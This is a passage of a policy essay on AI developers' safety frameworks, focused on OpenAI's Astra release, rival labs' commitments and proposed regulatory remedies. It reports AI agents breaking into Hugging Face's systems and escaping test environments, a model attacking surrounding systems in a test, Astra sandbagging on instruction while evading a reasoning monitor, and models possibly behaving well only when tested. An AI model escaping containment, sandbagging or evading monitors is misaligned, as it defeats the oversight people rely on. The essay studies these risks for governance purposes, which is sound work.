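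Other rules have partly filled the gap. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025, and the EU's code of practice requires every signatory, including OpenAI, to assess that risk. OpenAI (2026) still called the Preparedness Framework the "foundation" of its approach when it published a separate framework for legal compliance in May.

### Has OpenAI used its competitor clause?

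The 2025 revision also added a competitor clause. OpenAI may lower its safeguards in a category if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released, or even just developed, a model with High or Critical ability and without comparable safeguards. It must also meet these conditions:

- Lowering the safeguards does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change.
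- OpenAI's safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's, and it shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI does not appear to have ever invoked the clause. It has not publicly acknowledged doing so, and it justified Astra's release by arguing that its own safeguards were strong rather than that other developers' were weak.

But rivals can affect a decision even if OpenAI doesn't invoke the clause. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other factors, the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning other companies' models that have crossed the same threshold. Suppose OpenAI would normally want a filter that stops 99% of dangerous requests. If a rival's model already answers most of them, the group could conclude that 95% is sufficient. OpenAI might treat this as an ordinary judgment about the remaining risk, which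 it would not have to announce.

OpenAI relied partly on a milder version of this reasoning when it released gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Eric Wallace and other OpenAI researchers trained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. Even after this training, it was less capable than o3, which was below the High level. They also found that it added little to what other downloadable models could do, and wrote that both results contributed to the decision to release it. OpenAI did not need the competitor clause because the model had not crossed a threshold.

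### A disputed breach in February 2026

The strongest public allegation that OpenAI broke its framework concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model released in February 2026 that OpenAI treated as High for hacking. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that OpenAI had not put in place the protections against misalignment that its framework required at that level. If so, OpenAI may also have broken California's SB 53, which requires a developer to follow its own published framework.

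OpenAI replied that it needed these protections only if a model was both strong at hacking and able to act alone for long periods. It said it did not think this model met both conditions, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous.

The critics' reading fits the text better. OpenAI's list of required safeguards for High hacking ability included protections against misalignment before "large-scale internal deployment", with no exception for models that lack autonomy. The words about long-range autonomy appear in a neighbouring column, which explains the risk. OpenAI's reading does fit the rule's purpose, since a model that can't work alone for long is less likely to carry out an attack by itself. But a company that settles an ambiguity in its own favour after building the model gets much of the benefit of rewriting the rule without having to announce a change.

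### Astra, step by step

OpenAI was already slowing down before it had reason to think Astra had reached the Critical level. Earlier in the summer, its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a hacking test. Astra was not involved. Afterwards, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (a stage of training in which models learn by trial and error) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes this pause and the stricter security that followed.

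| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | The relevant part of its framework |
|---|---|---|
| August 7 | Said it could not rule out Critical ability, and paused Astra work that did not meet stricter security | Models forecast to reach Critical need extra safeguards during development |
| August 18 | Kept its largest planned training run on hold and announced a revision of the framework | OpenAI "expect[s]" to update the framework before any model reaches Critical |
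| August 28 | Restarted the large run under new security requirements | Safeguards must sufficiently minimize risk during development |
| September 1 | Confirmed the Critical rating and declared the safeguards sufficient | Halt development at Critical until OpenAI has specified a Critical standard |
| September 3 | Released Astra, with its advanced hacking abilities restricted | Safeguards must sufficiently minimize risk before release |

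It is doubtful whether OpenAI met its duty to halt, because it never stopped all work on Astra. Some training and testing already met the stricter requirements and continued, while many other jobs stayed on hold. The 2025 framework describes safeguards for the High level in detail but sets no standard for the Critical level, and OpenAI has not published one since. If the duty began on August 7, OpenAI probably did not fully comply, unless it had already specified a Critical standard privately.

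OpenAI can reply that the duty to halt applies to a model that has reached Critical, and that in early August it had only failed to rule this out. By the time it confirmed the rating, it considered the safeguards ready. This fits the rule's wording, but it means a developer can avoid ever having to halt by delaying its formal finding until the safeguards are finished. OpenAI did not fully exploit this weakness, since it paused some work more than three weeks before confirming the rating.

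OpenAI also released Astra before publishing the revision it had expected to finish by then. This was more a missed expectation than a broken promise, but OpenAI knew when it wrote the 2025 rules that they were incomplete for models at Astra's level, and it still used them to approve Astra.

### Were Astra's safeguards good enough?

OpenAI openly acknowledged what the model could do. Its staff gave Astra a widely used browser to attack and offered no expert help. OpenAI reports that after 29 hours the model had a working attack on a version that lacked some protections, and that it needed 12 more hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It also took control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

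OpenAI could have cited some test results to dispute the Critical rating if it had wanted a lower one. Irregular, an outside security firm, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 realistic challenges, compared with 34 for its predecessor, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Astra also failed all seven of the hardest challenges. Those failures are weak evidence of safety, because a model with a 35% chance of solving each one would still fail all seven about 5% of the time.

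OpenAI substantially restricted the release. In its tests, the version for ordinary users completed only 2.4% of requests to write a proof-of-concept exploit, compared with 92% for vetted defenders with "Daybreak Blue" access. OpenAI planned to give this access to a small group of testers before expanding it. Four outside companies tried to get around the safeguards and found no method that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious bypass. OpenAI's own searches found new ways to get help with exploits, which it then tried to block.

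The old rule might have allowed this release too. OpenAI could have used the 2.4% figure to argue that the ordinary version posed no more than a medium risk, and the 2023 text allowed it to count restricting access to trusted users as a safeguard. But the old rule would have required OpenAI to grade the protected model, and outsiders could then have challenged that grade.

The evidence is weaker for harm that Astra might cause without a malicious user. OpenAI relies mainly on training the model to behave well, with monitors as a second layer. In a test based on the Hugging Face incident, the previous model tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. However, OpenAI added a note on September 9 saying that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

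The monitors have also become less dependable. When researchers told Astra to do badly on purpose and hide it, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of cases on questions about dangerous knowledge, compared with nearly all cases for the previous model. OpenAI concluded that it "would likely be unable to catch it reliably" if a model tried this. The UK's AI Security Institute found abilities that could help Astra evade monitoring, but did not have time to finish testing Astra as an agent.

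In OpenAI's defence, Astra evaded the monitors because researchers told it to, and it could not hide more complex reasoning about mathematics. But if monitoring is weaker, the case for release depends more on the alignment tests, which a model could pass by behaving well only when it suspected it was being tested. OpenAI's framework does not state how much confidence is enough in this situation. OpenAI arguably met its limit by adding safeguards, but the standard was loose enough that a more cautious company could have decided against release on the same evidence.

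### What the slowdown cost, and why it happened

OpenAI said the new security had caused "great cost and delays" to its research. It estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing power needed for the monitored work. The safeguards also sometimes interrupt customers' harmless tasks, including ones unrelated to security. Outsiders can't measure the delay because OpenAI had not announced a release date. They know only that 27 days passed between the first warning and the release.

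A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of the delay to Astra's release (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026), which suggests that the government did not order the delay. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had always promised to act if a model's abilities outpaced safety work (*OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, Axios, 2026).

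Besides the framework, OpenAI had selfish reasons to slow down. The two-week training pause followed the Hugging Face break-in, and another break-in by a more capable model would have been disastrous for the company. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*, counts at least three escapes from OpenAI's test environments in three weeks, and notes that Astra made containment more important at a time when it kept failing. These other motives make Astra a weaker test of whether a written limit can overcome commercial pressure. The framework probably mattered most on August 7, when it gave staff an agreed threshold and a reason to act before they were certain.

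### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

In February 2025, Google DeepMind described its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that whether it adopted them might depend on other developers adopting similar ones. Anthropic reasoned similarly in 2026. DeepMind's wording was looser than OpenAI's clause because DeepMind did not promise to announce a change or to stay safer than the rival that prompted it.

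Meta's rules also depend on its rivals, since a danger that other companies' models already pose may not count as new.

xAI had no finished rules for much of 2025. It published a draft in February and promised a final version within three months, but published it on August 20, more than three months late. In the meantime, it released Grok 4. xAI could hardly break release limits it had not yet adopted, but it did break its promise to adopt them on time. It has since removed the two numerical limits in its framework, which weakened the text further.

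Several companies have also released models well before explaining how they tested them.

| Model | Release | First safety report | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4o | May 13, 2024 | August 8, 2024 | 87 days |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 25, 2025 | April 16, 2025 | 22 days |
| xAI's Grok 4 | July 9, 2025 | August 20, 2025 | 42 days |
| OpenAI's Astra | September 3, 2026 | September 3, 2026 | None |

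OpenAI published no separate report at all for GPT-4.1 in April 2025, on the grounds that it was not a frontier model.

Google called its first release of Gemini 2.5 Pro "experimental", and published the report before the model became generally available in June. The distinction meant little to the public, because free users had access within days of the first release. In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the commitments it made in Seoul. Google said it was honouring them. The lawmakers were right that Google had undermined the purpose of the commitments, which called for transparency. It is less clear that Google broke their terms, because they set no deadline for a report.

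When a company publishes a report late, outsiders cannot check its testing while the information could still affect the decision. The delay does not show that the company skipped its tests or released a model above its limit. California fixed much of this problem in January 2026, when SB 53 began requiring large developers to publish a report by the time they release a new frontier model.

Meta published its framework in February 2025 and released the first Llama 4 models two months later. It said its tests had found no plausible route to a catastrophic cyberattack, but it published few results that readers could use to check that claim. This is hard to call a breach, because Meta had not promised to publish detailed evidence.

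### What studies of several companies have found

Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on eight promises the companies had made to the US government from 2023 onward. The researchers turned the promises into a detailed rubric and looked for public evidence that each company had kept them. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. The average for protecting model weights from theft was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero on that promise.

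These scores measure what companies disclose, so a company that described mediocre security in detail might outscore one with excellent security that published nothing about it. The promises also came before most safety frameworks, so OpenAI's 83% does not mean it followed 83% of its release rules.

In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices* (2025), Sam Coggins and colleagues sorted the framework's provisions by whether each required, encouraged or merely allowed an action. They concluded that the framework guarantees no particular safeguard and lets the chief executive release a model with very dangerous abilities. The second conclusion follows from OpenAI's own text, which says its leadership can decide without the Safety Advisory Group, although the board can reverse the decision.

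However, a company may decide against a reckless release even when its rules permit one. OpenAI's leadership could have released Astra in early August but waited. To measure compliance properly, researchers would need to know every release decision, the risk estimate available at the time and the exact rule then in force. Companies publish some of this information for some models, but rarely for those they decide not to release.

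### Releases that companies delayed or restricted

OpenAI has held back models other than Astra. In July 2025, Altman postponed gpt-oss for more safety tests, noting that the company could not take back the weights once they were public. OpenAI released the model on August 5. In 2024, it had limited a voice-imitation tool to a small group of partners because of the risk of impersonation. Neither model had crossed a threshold in the framework, so OpenAI was willing to hold back releases even when its written rules did not require it.

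In August 2025, Google DeepMind released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a more powerful reasoning mode, with extra safeguards after deciding that the mode might be close to a threshold for helping people make weapons. As with Astra, the company treated uncertainty as a reason to add safeguards and released the mode once it considered them adequate.

A delayed release is not always evidence of caution, because a company loses little by holding back a weak product. In 2025 Meta postponed Behemoth, its largest Llama 4 model, reportedly because the improvement over earlier models was disappointing.

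Most delays that companies attributed to safety lasted weeks or a few months. Developers may have found adequate safeguards quickly, or they may have stopped looking for problems once waiting became too expensive. To tell which, we would need to see what a company did when its safeguards were still inadequate after a long delay. Anthropic's decision not to release Model 2 is at best a doubtful example. OpenAI has not yet publicly faced such a case with a model it badly wanted to sell.

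## What makes a limit hold when it becomes expensive?

A limit is more likely to hold if the developer doesn't have sole power to change it, estimate the risk and approve the release. Most proposed remedies take away one of these powers or make it more expensive to misuse. Similar remedies have worked in other industries, but usually when backed by a government that could stop the activity. In the United States, the proposals for AI are mostly still drafts or voluntary agreements.

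### Licensing

Under a licensing system, a regulator sets the limit, checks the company's estimate and decides whether the product may go on sale. The company therefore can't grant itself an exception or release the product before testing it.

Licensing kept the sedative thalidomide off the American market. In September 1960, a US company applied to sell it, and Frances Kelsey of the Food and Drug Administration asked for better evidence that it was safe. The company pressed her and her superiors for more than a year to approve the drug, but she could withhold approval without proving that it was dangerous. By the time the company withdrew its application in 1962, doctors had linked the drug to severe birth defects in thousands of babies in other countries.

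The NRC had a similar power over Davis-Besse and still let the owner wait, partly because its staff believed they needed proof that the plant was unsafe. A licence therefore protects the public best when the applicant has to prove safety. That would be hard on AI developers, because nobody can yet show that the probability of a catastrophe is below a strict limit. A regulator would have to refuse every powerful model or accept weaker evidence, and companies would lobby it over how weak that evidence could be.

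### A standards body

Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, proposed in July 2026 a route that could end in something close to licensing. His model is FINRA, a private organization that polices US brokers with their money and under a federal agency's supervision. The plan has four parts:

1. The body sets benchmarks that determine which models count as frontier models.
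2. Developers voluntarily share those models up to 30 days before release, and the body tests them for dangerous abilities and signs of deception.
3. Once the tests prove reliable, a model must pass them before anyone can deploy it in the US.
4. If the danger becomes serious enough, the body can coordinate a slowdown among developers.

The body would eventually write its own secret tests, so developers could not train their models to pass them. This would make it harder to lower an estimate or postpone a test. However, the essay doesn't specify how much risk a passing model may pose. Hassabis wanted the body working before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

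By September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were planning a body without government oversight, with the working name Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. It was to launch by the end of 2026 or in early 2027. According to 李's Chinese account of that report, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the White House had drafted an order for a joint public-private regulator, but the order stalled after the heads of Meta and Nvidia objected, and the White House told the three companies to agree among themselves first. SAFA would support outside testing, write incident-reporting rules, specify how developers should carry out their voluntary commitments, and accredit auditors. Its planners had not decided whether it would test models itself.

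The closest precedent is probably the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American utilities founded after Three Mile Island to inspect one another's plants. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees credited the institute with large improvements in safety but found that it relied on the NRC's power. For years, the institute's inspectors criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania with little effect. The utility replaced its top managers only after the NRC shut the plant in 1987 because operators had been sleeping on duty. SAFA would start without such a regulator to back it up.

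### Independent review and the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced a federal bill in July that would give outside reviewers government backing. OpenAI supports the bill's use of independent evaluators. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) is strictest for the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Each would have to hire a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department.

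The verifier would see unredacted records and judge whether the developer's safeguards were adequate, including for models the developer used only internally. At least every six months, it would send a report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not ask for a gentler version first. According to Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend the model for 45 days on a preliminary finding or 90 days on a full one.

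Outside review can fail if the company under review chooses and pays the reviewer. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. The auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, when 59% did. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), the economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some of the factories, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied, and the factories reduced their pollution.

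The FRONTIER Act would let the government revoke the licence of a verifier that approved inadequate safeguards, which gives verifiers a reason to be strict. But the developer would still hire its own verifier. Assigning verifiers at random and paying them from a common fund would fix this cheaply.

A bigger weakness is the bill's standard, which treats safeguards as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model with $20 billion of benefits could be allowed a 2% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, and one with $100 billion of benefits could be allowed a 10% chance. The limit would loosen as the release became more valuable, which is when a limit matters most. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, also objects that the developer, which has a strong incentive to release the model, would make this calculation first.

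Supporters think a more detailed standard would soon be out of date. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praises the bill for not putting technical standards into law. That is a good reason to leave test methods to the verifiers, but Congress or a regulator could still set the acceptable level of risk.

Reviewers also need a way to make companies act on what they find. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology says that reviews could become "a checkbox exercise" unless fixing problems is mandatory.

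### How far the American proposals have got

The rival proposals differ mainly in who could stop a model. Anthropic has shared its own draft bill with members of Congress. It would require the Commerce Department to persuade a federal judge before a model could be stopped, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The AI Kill Switch Act would give the power to the Department of Homeland Security. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the act covers only incidents outside structured testing, while OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face began inside a test.

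| Proposal | Who could stop a model | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's standards body | The body, once passing its tests became mandatory | Proposal |
| SAFA | Undecided | In planning |
| White House accord | The company itself | Six companies signed in September |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce Secretary | In a House committee, and Trahan is rewriting it |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Federal judge | Private draft |
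| AI Kill Switch Act | Department of Homeland Security | In a House committee |

The accord commits the companies to internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. It is voluntary, though President Trump called it "morally binding", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. On December 3, the companies agreed to hire the auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards by January 31, as CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports.

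The FRONTIER Act will expire with the current Congress in January unless it passes first. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan may proceed without Obernolte. The original version would have blocked states from imposing new duties of the same kind. Trahan's new outline would let stricter state laws survive, but she had not released the full text by late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Bills in US Congress on AI and biological weapon threats* reports that OpenAI backs the requirement for independent evaluators, but that support is not an endorsement of the whole bill.

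### Rules for changing the rule

A developer that keeps control of its limit can still make it harder to change, for example by promising 90 days' notice before loosening a rule, publishing its reasons and requiring its board's approval. These steps make it harder to raise the number, narrow the harms covered or switch to marginal risk, but they don't stop the developer from keeping the limit and lowering its estimate of the risk.

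If a 90-day notice period for rule changes had been in force in 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI would each have had to apply the old rule or delay a release. Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework the day before releasing o3.

A simple ban on revising a limit while a release is pending would work badly, because large developers release models so often that one is nearly always pending. It would be better to apply a looser limit only to models whose training starts after the company publishes that limit. The company would then be deciding before it had paid for the model or knew what the old limit would cost. Stricter limits could take effect immediately.

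Published reasons help most if someone has the authority to reject them. In 1981, when American carmakers were losing money, the government scrapped a rule that would have required airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. Insurers sued, and in 1983 the Supreme Court held that the government had not justified the change, partly because it had never considered requiring airbags alone. The government brought back a version of the rule the next year. No court reviews a developer's reasons in this way. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would have to publish its justification for a significant change within 30 days after making it, which is too late to stop a release.

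The evidence that board approval helps a limit hold is weaker. In 2021, a Delaware judge let shareholders sue Boeing's directors, partly because the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety before the 737 MAX crashes. The directors settled for $237.5 million, but their insurers paid. Directors also answer to shareholders, who may want an AI system released as much as the chief executive does.

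The best objection to all these procedures is that they also slow honest corrections. If loosening a rule takes 90 days and tightening it takes one day, a developer may hesitate to tighten a rule it isn't sure about. These drawbacks seem acceptable for a safety limit, but they are a reason to keep the notice period short.

### Making the developer pay for more of the harm

Liability works on the motive for loosening a limit, so in principle it discourages every way of doing so. A developer breaks even at a probability of G ÷ (s × H), where G is its gain from an early release, H is the total harm and s is the developer's share of it. If society gains B from the early release, society breaks even at B ÷ H. Setting the two equal gives

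s = G ÷ B

In the earlier example, the developer gained $2 billion, society as a whole gained $4 billion and the harm was $1 trillion. The developer should therefore bear half the harm, 50 times the 1% it bore there. Full liability would make it too cautious, because it would pay for all the harm and receive only half the benefit. It would wait at any risk above 0.2%, although the release would benefit society at any risk below 0.4%.

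The answer changes if the developer mostly takes customers from its rivals. Suppose $1.5 billion of its $2 billion gain is money its rivals lose, and nobody else benefits. Society then gains only $0.5 billion, so s = 2 ÷ 0.5 = 4, and the developer would have to pay four times the harm it caused.

Even the strictest law can't close the gap for the largest disasters, because a bankrupt company can't pay. In the first example, a developer worth $100 billion would still break even at a 2% chance of disaster, five times society's 0.4%.

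The law professor Gabriel Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, proposed making developers pay for catastrophic risks when a smaller accident reveals them. Suppose a type of failure has a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster and a one-in-100 chance of causing a $50 million accident. The expected loss from the disaster is $100 million. To make the developer bear it in advance, a court would add

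$100 million ÷ 0.01 = $10 billion

to the damages for the small accident. That is 200 times the actual harm, while the Supreme Court suggested in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation. So legislators would probably have to authorize such awards. Courts would also need an estimate of the disaster's probability, which is the number developers are least able to provide.

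Compulsory insurance makes the developer pay for the risk before anything goes wrong. If an insurer covers $50 billion of damage and thinks there is a 1% chance of having to pay all of it in a year, a fair premium is $500 million a year. Halving the risk would save the developer $250 million a year. The developer could not easily understate the risk, because the insurer would lose money if the estimate were too low. But if the premium doesn't depend on the developer's precautions, insurance reduces the developer's incentive to be careful.

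American nuclear operators have had to carry insurance since 1957. Each now buys $500 million of cover per site. If an accident costs more, all of them contribute up to roughly $160 million per reactor, which brings the total to about $16 billion. So every operator has a reason to care about the others' safety and to cooperate with the industry's own inspectors. A similar pool would give AI developers a reason to complain about a careless rival instead of copying it. But the nuclear law caps what the operators owe, so the public bears much of the cost of an accident that exceeds the pool.

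Insurers may not want to cover harm from AI. In November 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that several had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from ordinary policies. Insurers have no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a premium, and one bad model could lead to thousands of claims at once.

The fines in the current bills are too small to replace liability. The ordinary maximum under the FRONTIER Act is $1 million a day for each violation, or $30 million a month. Defying an emergency order would cost up to $10 million a day, and the AI Kill Switch Act would raise this to $20 million, or $600 million a month. If a month's delay costs $2 billion, a developer facing a single violation would still save money by ignoring the order. The FRONTIER Act would also make wilful violations of emergency orders a crime, which would probably worry executives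 more.

### Promises that bind only if rivals join

A developer can promise to keep a limit if its main rivals do the same. Once they all join, none of them can argue that keeping the limit would only hand the market to a less careful company. This addresses the switch to marginal risk. It should also appeal to companies whose leaders would prefer to slow down together, as Hassabis and Amodei say they would.

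Developers that agreed to a limit would need to know if one of them broke it. Amodei has proposed giving outside evaluators "employee-like access" to AI companies. Elon Musk suggested in September that developers, including several Chinese ones, test each other's models before release. Rivals are motivated to find faults, but they might also exaggerate them, copy what they see, or go easy on each other.

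Suppose inspectors have a 30% chance each month of noticing a secret training run. If the run takes three months, they catch it with probability

1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66%

If cheating is worth $2 billion, the penalty would have to exceed about $3 billion to deter it. Inspectors have a fair chance of finding large training runs because these use so many chips and so much electricity. They would have a much harder time detecting a better training method that a small team developed on ordinary equipment.

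Competition law creates another problem, because an agreement among rivals to delay their products looks like an agreement to restrict supply. American courts have been unsympathetic to safety as a defence. In 1978, the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, which the society had defended by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. Companies can also use joint agreements to delay safety measures. In 1969, the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled without admitting it.

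Common standards can also exclude competitors. In 1980, makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring recruited 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote against plastic pipes. CNA reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* that the head of the AI company Cohere has accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. The worry is reasonable because SAFA's founders would help decide which models have to pass expensive tests.

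Congress could exempt narrow safety agreements from antitrust law, or have a regulator approve them. Two senators have proposed amending the annual defence bill to address collaboration on AI security risks. The amendment's text on GovInfo takes its definition of antitrust laws from a cybersecurity act that already lets companies share information about threats. Sharing warnings carries much less legal risk than agreeing not to release a model, so a joint pause would probably need broader protection. A limit that the government imposed on every developer would avoid the antitrust problem.

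### Punishing broken promises

In mid-October 2026, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, according to Axios, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. The FTC has not publicly accused either company of breaking a safety promise.

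The FTC can act against companies that mislead consumers. It usually can't fine a company for a first deception, but it can obtain an order and seek penalties if the company breaks it. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating a 2012 privacy order. The threat of such penalties could discourage a developer from secretly granting exceptions to its own limit, but it would not stop one from openly loosening the limit, as Anthropic did in February. The FTC would also have to show that the promise mattered to customers, which is harder for a promise about global catastrophes than for one about privacy.

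Large penalties for breaking a limit might lead companies to promise less. Suppose a clear limit is worth $100 million to a developer in trust and sales, and there is a 10% chance that the developer will break it. A $500 million penalty has an expected cost of $50 million, so the promise is still worth making. A $5 billion penalty raises the expected cost to $500 million, so the developer would do better to promise only "appropriate" safeguards.

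It is too early to tell whether companies are promising less to avoid punishment. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment and xAI removed its numerical limits before the FTC confirmed its inquiries. The problem arises only if companies are allowed to choose how much to promise. The FRONTIER Act would have the government set minimum requirements for safety frameworks. If those requirements included a clear statement of acceptable risk, developers could not avoid punishment by being vague.

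### When a limit ought to give way

A limit that nobody can change is dangerous if it is set at the wrong level. In 1958, Congress banned any food additive that caused cancer in people or animals, however small the dose. As chemists learned to detect smaller traces, the rule came to cover smaller risks. In 1987, the National Research Council found that the rule could keep new pesticides off the market while older, more dangerous ones stayed in use. Congress did not exempt pesticide residues from the rule until 1996.

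A strict limit can also move risk elsewhere. US aviation regulators have declined to require separate safety seats for babies on planes, because some parents would drive instead of buying an extra ticket, and driving is more dangerous.

The same could happen with AI. Suppose a strict limit cuts the annual risk from regulated models from 1% to 0.2%, but a fifth of users switch to unregulated models that would pose a 5% risk if everyone used them. If the risk from each kind of model is proportional to its share of use, the total becomes

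0.8 × 0.2% + 0.2 × 5% = 1.16%

which is higher than before. If only a tenth of users switched, the total would fall to 0.68%. So the effect depends on how many users leave and how dangerous the alternatives are, which a regulator could try to measure before setting the limit.

These are good arguments for revising limits, but not for letting a developer revise one when it gets in the way of a release. A regulator could review each limit on a fixed date, say every two years, and state beforehand what evidence would justify raising or lowering it. Someone with no stake in the release could decide whether a limit should change sooner. The developer could still argue that the limit was wrong, but would have to keep to it until that person agreed.
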